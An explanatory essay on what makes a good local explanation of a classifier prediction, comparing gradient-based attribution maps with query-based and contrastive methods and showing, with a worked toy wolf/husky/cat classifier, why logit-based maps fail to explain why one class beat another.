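# What makes a good explanation of a single classifier prediction, and whether gradient maps provide one

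## What is a local explanation, and how is one produced?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Early AI systems reached their conclusions through logical steps over readable symbols, and could print those steps. A neural network instead learns a very long calculation from examples. Anyone with access to the network can follow the arithmetic, but doing so won't show a doctor why the network assigned a particular patient to the class "flu".

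A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates local explanations with the example of a flu patient. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can check this list against medical knowledge. The list doesn't show how the model treats other patients, and a symptom that matters a lot for this patient may hardly matter across the whole clinic.

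Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the thing that explains it the explanans. With a classifier, the explanandum is one output for one input, where "output" can mean the label, the probability that the model attaches to the label, or the raw score from which the probability comes. The explanans can be a heatmap over the pixels, a list of weighted features, a small readable model, or a second input that gets a different label.

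### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Take a toy classifier with three features, ears (e), snow (s) and fur (f), each a number from 0 to 1 for how much of it a photograph shows. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each of three classes:

- wolf = 2e + 3s + 2f
- husky = 1 + 2e + s + 2f
- cat = e + 2f

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A photograph with all three inputs at their maximum, (1, 1, 1), has logits 7, 6 and 3. Their exponentials are about 1,097, 403 and 20, so the probabilities are about 0.72 for wolf, 0.27 for husky and 0.01 for cat. The label is the class with the highest logit, here wolf.

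Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that an input which contributes equally to every logit contributes nothing to the probabilities. Fur is such an input in the toy example because it adds 2f to all three logits, which cancels out.

The toy copies the fault of a real classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow (or a light background at the bottom) and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. In the toy, the cat logit is never the highest, and the wolf logit minus the husky logit is 2s − 1, so the prediction is "wolf" exactly when s is above 0.5.

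### What counts as a cause inside a classifier

According to most accounts, explaining an event means citing causes of it, but theories differ on what a cause is. On the counterfactual theory, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Interventionist theories define causation by what happens to E when someone intervenes to change C. In a classifier, we can apply both ideas by changing one feature, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the output changes. Here is the result for the toy at (1, 1, 1).

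| Change | Wolf logit | Wolf probability | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 7 | 0.72 | wolf |
| ears to 0 | 5 | 0.71 | wolf |
| snow to 0 | 4 | 0.24 | husky |
| fur to 0 | 5 | 0.72 | wolf |

All three features are causes of the logit. Only ears and snow are causes of the probability, and the effect of ears is very small. Snow is the only cause of the label.

The computer scientist Tim Miller recommends that AI researchers use a formal version of this test, due to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In Miller's paraphrase in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if the facts and the event both hold, the event would not have occurred under some other values of those facts, and the set contains nothing irrelevant. "Snow is 1" is an actual cause of the label "wolf", but "snow is 1 and fur is 1" is not, because fur is irrelevant to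 the label.

A cause in this sense is a cause of the model's output, and it may have nothing to do with the animal. A correct explanation of this classifier has to cite snow, even though snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. The experiment is also harder to interpret for real photographs than for the toy example, because blanking out a patch of pixels produces an image unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

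### Methods that use the derivative

An attribution is a number that a method assigns to an input feature to express its share in, or influence on, the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual display as a heatmap in the shape of the input, with red for features that raise the target output and blue for features that lower it. When the attributions come from the derivative of the model's output, the heatmap is a gradient map. In the formulas below, y is the logit of the class being explained and xᵢ is the i-th feature.

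The plain gradient is just the derivative, taken at the input:

wᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argue for gradient maps by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the derivatives are that function's weights. A small change to a bright pixel on their map would change the score a lot, though the map doesn't show in which direction because it plots absolute values. They use the logit rather than the probability. They give their reason when describing a companion method, which generates an image to maximise a class's score. Lowering the other classes' scores can raise a class's probability, and they wanted to look at one class only. Using the logit therefore leaves out any comparison between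 classes.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues interpret this as a first-order estimate of how setting the feature to zero would change the output. The estimate is exact when the logit is linear but can be very inaccurate otherwise.

A one-feature example in Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, shows how badly the plain gradient can fail. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard network component, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient gives x no credit, although the output depends only on x. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that gradient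 times input mitigates this problem, but in this example it also gives x no credit, because 2 × 0 = 0.

Integrated gradients is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever might have caused the output. For object recognition they use a black image. The method averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

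IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output. The method is written for an output between 0 and 1, but the formula also works for a logit. In the example, with the baseline at 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is one half, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

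Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works further inside the network. An image network passes the picture through layers of feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where some learned pattern occurs. Write Aₖ for the k-th map of the last such layer and Z for the number of cells in it. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the logit over each map to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

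αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for some common networks, which software stretches to fit the original picture. It marks regions, whereas the other three methods mark single pixels.

The toy model has no inner layers, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the other three methods all give the same attributions for the wolf logit at (1, 1, 1): 2 for ears, 3 for snow and 2 for fur. They agree because the logit is linear and every feature equals 1. This makes the toy model about the easiest case for a gradient method, and any fault that shows up on it can't come from flat spots or curvature.

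### Methods that query the model

The alternative to taking derivatives is to feed the model inputs and study its outputs. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) named one form of this "model induction" in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened its research programme on the subject. The call lists model induction as one of three strategies. "Deep explanation" alters deep networks so that they learn features people can make sense of, and "interpretable models" replaces them with models that have a readable structure. Model induction leaves the original model unchanged, experiments on it as a black box, and infers an approximate model that people can read. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists "model distillation" and the "student-teacher approach" as other names for it.

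The example that DARPA gives is LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, which fits a local surrogate: a simple model that imitates the original in the neighbourhood of one input. In symbols, the explanation of input x is the model g, out of a family G of readable models, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, πₓ gives more weight to inputs near x, L measures how much g differs from f under that weighting, and Ω penalizes complexity, for example by counting the nonzero weights in g. In LIME, G is usually the set of linear models whose inputs indicate which words or image patches are present.

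Model induction can also be global. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on people's preferences among recipes, queried the networks, and fitted logical rules to their outputs. They did this both around single inputs and for the networks as a whole.

SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, the Shapley value. Let v(T) be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set T. Reveal the features one at a time and record how much the expected output moves when feature i comes up. That depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

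φᵢ = Σ ( |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) )

The sum runs over every set T that lacks i, and M is the number of features. The attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output, so the whole distribution of inputs serves as the baseline. Suppose the toy's features are independent and each averages 0.5. The average wolf logit is then 3.5, and the remaining 3.5 divides into 1 for ears, 1.5 for snow and 1 for fur. (For linear models the paper gives the starting value as the model's constant term, but the sum only comes out right that way if the features average zero.)

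Lundberg and Lee also propose treating any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. LIME and SHAP then produce the same kind of model, since both replace the original model with a sum of one term per feature. With a particular choice of weights and penalty, LIME's regression returns Shapley values.

A counterfactual example contains no attributions at all. It is the nearest input with a different label:

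x* = the x′ that minimises distance(x, x′) subject to label(x′) ≠ label(x)

For the toy classifier at (1, 1, 1), this is the same photograph with snow just under 0.5, which it classifies as husky. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

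### What people expect of an explanation

These methods can disagree, and mathematics alone does not always settle which is right. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3 and whose baselines are both zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it determines the output, while the Shapley rule splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who report this case, concede that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

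Miller has a more general complaint that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuition of what a good explanation is, and that experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. The supporting figures are thin and come from *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), which reviewed the reading list of one workshop. Of 17 relevant papers, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, one built its algorithm on such research, and four tested their method with data from human behavioural studies. LIME was among these 11, though its inventors had run several experiments with people, for which Miller and colleagues praise the work. The complaint still fits the derivative-based methods fairly well. The inventors of integrated gradients justified it with axioms because they could find no experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly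 behaved model, but an axiom about credit is itself an intuition about good explanation.

To find a firmer basis than intuition, Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew four findings from them. Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. They are also selected, because people expect only one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and certain biases govern the choice. Causes explain better than statistics, and people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless they are also given a cause for the generalisation itself. Finally, explanations are social. They transfer knowledge from one person to another, and the explainer bases them on what the other person already seems to believe.

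On Miller's view, then, finding causes is only part of explaining, and someone given the full list of causes still has to do the rest. By that standard, a heatmap with a number for each of 10,000 pixels can help produce an explanation but isn't one yet.

An explanation can fit all four findings and still be false of the model. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when the aim is to get a person to act in some positive way. DARPA's call likewise invited methods that "rationalize" a system's reasoning through story generation. Someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs protection against explanations that are convincing but false, so faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually drives the output, has to be judged separately from plausibility, the degree to which it looks right to a person. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's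 Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, add a practical demand, insisting that an explanation be measured by how much it helps its users, which requires experiments on people.

Taken together, these demands give seven criteria for a local explanation:

- it accounts for the actual class as against a stated alternative;
- it picks out, from all the features that contributed, the few that a person would single out as causes;
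- the features it names are necessary for the prediction (without them it would have been different), or sufficient for it (they secure it whatever the other features are, within a stated range), or both;
- it is short enough to take in, and uses terms its reader already has;
- it is faithful to the model;
- it narrows down how the model behaves on inputs other than this one;
- people who have seen it predict the model's outputs better than people who have not, a property called simulatability.

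## Why this class rather than which other?

The first of the seven criteria is that an explanation should say why the classifier predicted this class rather than a stated alternative. Philosophers call the outcome that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil, so in "Why wolf rather than husky?" the fact is wolf and the foil is husky. Most people who ask "Why wolf?" don't mention a foil, and it isn't obvious that they have one in mind, or that it would matter if they did.

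In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which is defined partly by its alternatives. A why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is a set of possible outcomes that includes the topic, and the question presupposes that only the topic came true. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason the questioner wants, such as a motive or a chain of events. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If they want to know why he ate it rather than refusing it, the answer has to be about his motives.

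Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it favours the topic over its rivals, which it can do even while making the topic less probable. Suppose there are a thousand possible outcomes, and ten of them, including the one that occurred, start with a probability of 0.099 each. After the answer, the actual outcome has a probability of 0.090 and each of the others has about 0.0009. (The published figure for the others is 0.00001, but then the probabilities would add up to only 0.1.) The actual outcome is slightly less probable than before, but it is now far more probable than any other. The same can happen in a classifier with many classes, because a feature that raises the wolf logit a little and the cat logit a lot can lower the probability of wolf while favouring wolf over husky.

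### How a foil narrows the causes

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and causal histories are enormous. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Someone who asks why one event happened rather than another is asking for the part of its history that would not also have belonged to the history of the alternative.

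His example is why he went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He went there because Monash University, which is in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause of going to any of the others, so it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne.

Nobody can therefore explain why a chance process gave one outcome rather than another, because nothing that happened beforehand distinguishes the two. This would be a problem for a classifier that drew its label at random from the softmax probabilities, but not for one that computes its label by fixed arithmetic.

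In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton accepts the Monash answer but not the rule behind it. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would then no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it would still satisfy the rule, because it caused the trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Applying the rule to invitations in general, instead of particular ones, makes things worse. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the rule would reject the good answer when only Monash invited him.

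Under Lipton's Difference Condition, the answer must cite a cause of the fact to which nothing corresponds in the case of the foil. The Monash invitation qualifies as long as Oxford didn't send one. The liking for trains fails either way. Lipton admits that "corresponds" needs clarifying, since Cambridge didn't invite him either, and that absence is irrelevant. The condition is also hard to apply when the foil has no actual case of its own. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with. The ideal experiment would compare a thing with itself in a world where the effect did not happen. Nobody can observe such a world, so people use a similar actual case instead.

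Both difficulties are much smaller for a classifier. The corresponding event is just the value of the same feature. Anyone with access to the model can rerun it on the same photograph with the snow removed, though the earlier caution about altered photographs applies.

A foil also makes vague questions answerable. A runner can lose a race in countless ways, so it is hard to say what would have been different if Johnson had lost, but easier if he had lost to Christie. The foil also holds fixed whatever it shares with the fact, even if the questioner doesn't know what that is. If the question is why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, the answer may be the drought. If the question is why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not, the answer may be that its government failed to stock food.

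Lipton gives a practical reason for wanting this. A complete explanation of why a car belches black smoke might not help its owner, because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one might just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to lead to the fault. A developer repairing the wolf classifier has the same problem. Removing fur would lower the wolf logit but fix nothing, because fur cancels out.

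### Foils that nobody states

The psychologist Denis Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, holds that every why-question has an implied "rather than", which the listener has to work out. "Why did the US drop the atom bomb on Japan?" can mean "rather than go on fighting with conventional weapons", and the official justification was that the bomb spared the Allies a costly campaign across the Pacific islands. If the question means "rather than on North Korea in 1951", the answer is that in 1945 the US didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies. The war with Japan was also necessary for the decision, but it doesn't explain the choice of weapon, because a conventional campaign would have required it too.

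According to Hilton, listeners contrast an event with the normal case by default, but explicit wording can change the contrast. Observers who explain why a roommate chose chemistry tend to cite something about the roommate, while people explaining their own choice tend to cite something about chemistry. Hilton reports an experiment by Ann McGill (1989) in which this difference was much smaller when the question was why "you in particular" chose chemistry. This is fairly good evidence that the two groups had been answering questions with different foils.

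People can get the foil wrong. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that's where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed at all.

A program asked "Why wolf?" lacks the shared background that helps a human listener guess the foil, the alternative the user has in mind. A designer can build in a default, but the obvious choices differ. The foil could be the runner-up class, all the other classes together, or the class the user expected, which the program can learn only by asking. In the toy classifier the runner-up is husky, so with that default, a user who expected a cat would learn why the classifier chose wolf over husky, not why it chose wolf over cat.

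### Two outcomes of one case, or two cases

Miller builds on the Halpern–Pearl account of actual causes to turn Lipton's condition into a definition that a program could apply. The definition covers two kinds of question. A counterfactual question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P occurred and Q is a hypothetical, incompatible outcome of the same case. A bi-factual question has the form "Why P here but Q there?", where both outcomes occurred, in different cases.

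The answer to a counterfactual question is a pair of settings of the same variables, X = x for the fact and X = y for the foil, that meets five conditions:

- X = x is at least part of an actual cause of P;
- Q did not happen;
- X = y would be at least part of a cause of Q in some hypothetical situation that the model allows;
- the two settings have no value in common, which is the Difference Condition;
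- no larger set of variables meets the other four.

A bi-factual question does not require looking for a hypothetical situation, because X = y only has to be part of a cause of Q in the second case.

Miller gives the example of a program that sorts arthropods by their features. In its table, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. All of the bee's features are causes of the label "bee", but only the stinger and the number of wings explain why the label is "bee" rather than "fly". Miller also proves that changing all the differing features to the foil's values produces the foil. Changing only one may not be enough, since an insect with a stinger and two wings matches nothing in the table and gets the label "unknown".

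Here are both kinds of question put to the toy classifier, whose inputs are ears, snow and fur.

| Question | Contrast | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why is (1, 1, 1) a wolf rather than a husky? | the same photograph with the label "husky" | snow is 1, and a husky would need it below 0.5 |
| Why is (1, 1, 1) a wolf but (0.4, 0, 0.9) a husky? | another photograph that is in fact a husky to the model | snow is 1 here and 0 there |

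The two photographs in the second question also differ in ears and fur, but the answer leaves these out because neither is a cause of the label. Listing the differences between two inputs would therefore not answer the question.

"Why wolf rather than cat?" needs a different sort of answer, because the toy never outputs "cat". When a foil can't happen, Miller recommends saying so instead of looking for a difference. One can still ask why wolf scored higher than cat. The gap between their logits is e + 3s, so ears and snow both contribute to it, whereas ears contribute nothing to the gap between wolf and husky.

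Bi-factual questions matter in practice. Miller cites a study in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that answered such requests. The same kind of question arises when a retrained model gives an old input a different label, or when two very different inputs unexpectedly get the same label.

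Miller distinguishes a contrastive cause from a contrastive explanation, which leaves out whatever the questioner already knows. Someone looking at the photograph can see the snow but doesn't know that the model uses it to tell wolves from huskies. An explanation can include that rule under Miller's most general definition, which allows statements about the model as well as the values of its inputs.

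### Is the contrast just a conjunction?

Some philosophers have doubted that "rather than" adds anything. In Miller's account of the debate, Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" is equivalent to the ordinary question "Why P and not Q?", and David-Hillel Ruben had already treated a contrastive explanation as a conjunction of the histories of the two events. If they are right, an explainer needs no special theory of contrast and can just explain why the fact happened and why the foil didn't.

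Lipton replies that explaining a conjunction ("P and not Q") requires far more than explaining a contrast ("P rather than Q"). In Miller's example, knowing only how many wings an insect has is not enough to give the causes of the label "bee", but it is enough to explain why the insect is a bee rather than a fly.

Another argument, close to one that Lipton makes about incompatible foils, starts from the fact that the classifier gives each photograph exactly one label. "Wolf and not husky" is therefore true in the same cases as "wolf and not cat", and both are equivalent to "wolf". If the contrastive question were only about the conjunction, changing the foil could never change the answer, but it does. The objectors are right that a full account of the model contains every contrastive answer. However, so does the network's arithmetic, and the difficulty is finding the relevant part.

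Another reduction works better. Following a suggestion of Lipton's, Miller shows that "Why P rather than Q?" can be recast as "Why P, assuming that it had to be either P or Q?" For a softmax classifier, this means deleting every class except P and Q. With just wolf and husky left, the probabilities depend only on 2s − 1, so fur and ears drop out automatically.

### Weight of evidence

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, build the same assumption into a method. They want explanations to be contrastive and also exhaustive, meaning that they account for the rejection of every other class. Their tool is an old statistical quantity, the weight of evidence. For evidence e, a hypothesis h and a rival h′, it is

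woe(h/h′ : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

It is positive if the evidence is more likely under h than under h′. Bayes' rule then gives

log [ P(h | e) / P(h′ | e) ] = log [ P(h) / P(h′) ] + woe(h/h′ : e)

The left-hand side is how strongly the model favours h over h′ given the input. For a softmax classifier, it equals the difference between the two logits. The right-hand side splits this into how strongly the model would favour h over h′ without the input and how much the input changes that.

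Take some invented figures for how often three diseases come with three symptoms, and use natural logarithms.

| Symptom | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia | Weight for flu against cold | Weight for flu against pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fever | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.08 | 0 |
| sneezing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 1.39 |
| headache | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.69 |

If colds are twice as common as flu, the log-odds of flu over a cold start at −0.69. Assuming that the symptoms are independent within each disease, a patient with all three ends up at about 0.69, or odds of two to one for flu. All the evidence for flu here comes from fever. When the alternative is pneumonia, fever provides no evidence for flu, and the weight of sneezing changes sign. A list of symptom weights "for flu" can't show these differences without a stated alternative.

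With many classes, the method rules them out in stages. It might first show why the model favours viral diseases over bacterial ones, then why it favours flu over other viral diseases. It can also group features so a doctor doesn't face thousands of separate weights.

The formula needs the probability of the input given a class, but most classifiers compute the probability of a class given the input. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the classifier's predictions, and where a full version is infeasible, they treat the features as independent within each class. Under this assumption, a feature that the classifier ignores can still receive weight. If snowy photographs usually contain trees, trees will count as evidence for wolf over husky, even though they have no effect on the label. The explanation makes the foil explicit, but the features it cites need not be causes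 of the prediction, as Lipton and Miller require them to be.

To test whether people could use the method, the team gave ten machine-learning practitioners a tutorial of about 40 minutes, then interviewed them as they worked with it. The model was a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features. Seven of the ten struggled with the starting probabilities of the classes, and most ended up ignoring or misusing them, though they could still answer the questions that depended on them. Two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value. Seven used the staged explanations to answer accurately why the model had not chosen certain categories. This is encouraging but weak evidence that contrast itself helps, because the study did not compare the method with another explanation method, and the team had chosen questions for that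 part that only the staged explanations could answer precisely.

### The contrast criterion

An explanation of a prediction must name its foil, which can be another class for the same input or another input with its own output. The features it cites must also distinguish the prediction from the foil. If the question is about a label, each cited feature must be a cause of the label and have a different value in the foil's case, and changing all such features to the foil's values should produce the foil. If the question is about scores, each cited feature must change the gap between the two classes' scores. For "Why wolf rather than husky?", "snow" meets these requirements but "ears, snow and fur" does not, even though all three features raise the wolf logit.

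## Do gradient maps say why one class beat another?

The usual gradient map is computed from the logit of a single class. For the toy classifier at (1, 1, 1), the derivatives of the wolf logit are 2 for ears, 3 for snow and 2 for fur. Fur gets two thirds as much weight as snow although it has no effect on any probability, so the map fails the contrast criterion. More fundamentally, anyone with access to the model can change the map almost arbitrarily without changing any prediction.

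### One set of predictions, many maps

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove this in a few lines. Take any function of the input, g(x), and add it to every logit. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels:

exp(y_c + g) / Σₖ exp(yₖ + g) = exp(y_c) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

Adding the same function g of the input to every class's logit y_c leaves all the probabilities unchanged for every input, but it changes the gradients of the logits, because ∇(y_c + g) = ∇y_c + ∇g, where ∇ is the list of derivatives with respect to the features. Since g can be any function, the map can take any shape.

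In the toy classifier, adding g = 5f − 3s to every logit makes the wolf logit 2e + 7f, the husky logit 1 + 2e − 2s + 7f, and the cat logit e − 3s + 7f. At (1, 1, 1) the logits rise from 7, 6 and 3 to 9, 8 and 5, but the probabilities are still 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The new classifier gives the same probabilities as the old one on every possible photograph, but the gradient of its wolf logit is (2, 0, 7). The map now gives snow, the only cause of the label, a value of zero and gives fur the largest value. Gradient times input and integrated gradients (with a baseline of zero) give the same numbers here, so they have the same fault.

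Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image network. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of its last pooling layer and added 10 times the total to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The predictions didn't change, and neither did the Grad-CAM maps computed from the probabilities. Further training would not undo the alteration, because it doesn't affect the training loss. Lerma and Lucas point out that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change, and that it would be hard to notice.

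*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) finds the same weakness in class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map by the classifier's own final-layer weights. Adding a constant to every class's weight for one feature map brightens the heatmap wherever that feature is active. Subtracting a large constant makes the heatmap show evidence for the class as evidence against it. The paper proposes training a second output layer on the same features, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, and drawing the map from that layer. On most of the paper's tests, the new maps were better at picking out regions that preserve the network's confidence, though one combination of network and method did clearly worse on car photographs. The larger problem is that the new map describes an output layer that didn't make the prediction.

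Two classifiers that always agree must have the same answer to "Why wolf rather than husky?", at least as far as the input features go, so a map that differs between them can't be that answer. A defender of logit maps could reply that nobody adds 5f − 3s to a real network, and that the altered network does compute something different inside. Both points are fair. Logit maps correctly explain why the wolf logit is 7, with (2, 3, 2) for the original toy and (2, 0, 7) for the altered one, but few people care about the logit for its own sake.

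### Subtracting the other classes

The simplest fix is to take the gradient of the difference between two logits. The wolf gradient is (2, 3, 2) and the husky gradient is (2, 1, 2), so the gradient of wolf minus husky is (0, 2, 0), which is nonzero only for snow. Adding g to both logits doesn't change their difference, so it doesn't change this map either.

The other repair is to differentiate the probability, which doesn't require choosing a single foil. To see what this does, start with the logarithm of the probability of the target class t:

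log p_t = y_t − log Σₖ exp(yₖ)

Its gradient is

∇log p_t = ∇y_t − Σₖ pₖ∇yₖ

The sum includes the target class. Taking the target's share out leaves (1 − p_t)∇y_t, minus the shares of the other classes, whose probabilities add up to 1 − p_t. Dividing those probabilities by their total gives one weight for each rival class s:

α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t) = exp(y_s) / Σ exp(yₖ), summed over every class k except t

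Since ∇p_t = p_t∇log p_t, the gradient of the probability is

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) × ( ∇y_t − Σ α_s∇y_s ), summed over every class s except t

The expression in brackets is the target's gradient minus a weighted average of its rivals' gradients. The weights add up to 1, so a shift adds ∇g to both terms, and the two additions cancel.

For the toy example at (1, 1, 1), the exponentials are about 403 for husky and 20 for cat, so their weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The weighted average of the husky gradient (2, 1, 2) and the cat gradient (1, 0, 2) is about (1.95, 0.95, 2). Subtracting this from the wolf gradient (2, 3, 2) gives (0.05, 2.05, 0). The fur entry is now zero, and the ears entry is slightly positive because ears count more towards wolf than towards cat. The factor p_t(1 − p_t) is 0.20, so the gradient of the probability itself is about (0.01, 0.41, 0).

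*ECSEL* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for proportional changes in a feature. The feature raises a class's probability only if its gradient for that class exceeds the probability-weighted average over all the classes. Fur's gradient is 2 for every class, so it never exceeds the average.

The bracketed expression is also the gradient of log [p_t / (1 − p_t)], the log-odds of the target against all the other classes together. The foil is therefore "any other class", with the most probable of those classes weighted most heavily. These log-odds are close to the quantity that the weight of evidence divides among features, but here they come from the classifier and need no second model.

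Using log-odds also avoids a practical problem with probabilities. The gradient of the probability contains the factor p_t(1 − p_t), which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain, so the whole gradient shrinks. The factor is the same for every feature, so it dims the map without changing its pattern. The gradient of the log-odds doesn't contain it. Because of this shrinkage, Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, although they generally favour probabilities and recommend them for integrated gradients.

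A user with a particular foil in mind can also get a contrastive map from the training loss. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) compute the loss the network would incur if the foil were the correct label, and feed its gradient into Grad-CAM. For a foil q, this gradient is Σₖ pₖ∇yₖ − ∇y_q. If the network is almost certain of its prediction, this is nearly the gradient of the predicted class's logit minus the foil's, so the method approximates the simplest repair.

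In the paper's examples, the map for "Why spoonbill?" covers the bird's body, and the map for "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" picks out its neck. But the choice of foil often matters less. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the paper reports that most of the 999 possible foils give the same map, centred on the dog's face. Using a boxer, which looks similar, as the foil shifts the emphasis to the snout. These examples cover only a few images, and the paper doesn't measure how accurate the maps are.

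Subtracting the foil protects a map only against shifts common to all classes, so contrastive maps can still be fragile in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a very fine ripple to the loss can change its gradient enormously while hardly changing the loss itself.

### Logit or probability in practice

Developers can choose between the logit and the probability without meaning to. Wang and Wang (2022) observe in *Why Not Other Classes?* that classifiers written with the PyTorch library usually leave out the final softmax. Standard explanation tools then differentiate the logit, even for integrated gradients, which was designed for a probability. Two people can therefore run integrated gradients on the same network while one explains the logit and the other explains the probability.

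Studies disagree on whether maps are better when computed from logits or from probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests maps on networks with a planted trigger, so the pixels that should be highlighted are known in advance. Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities, integrated gradients and similar methods did better with logits, and results for plain gradient methods were mixed. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the opposite for its own variant of integrated gradients, which scored worse with logits in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. These scores don't settle which to use, because the choice changes what the map explains, and a map can score well but still leave out the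 foil.

### Does the contrastive version work on real networks?

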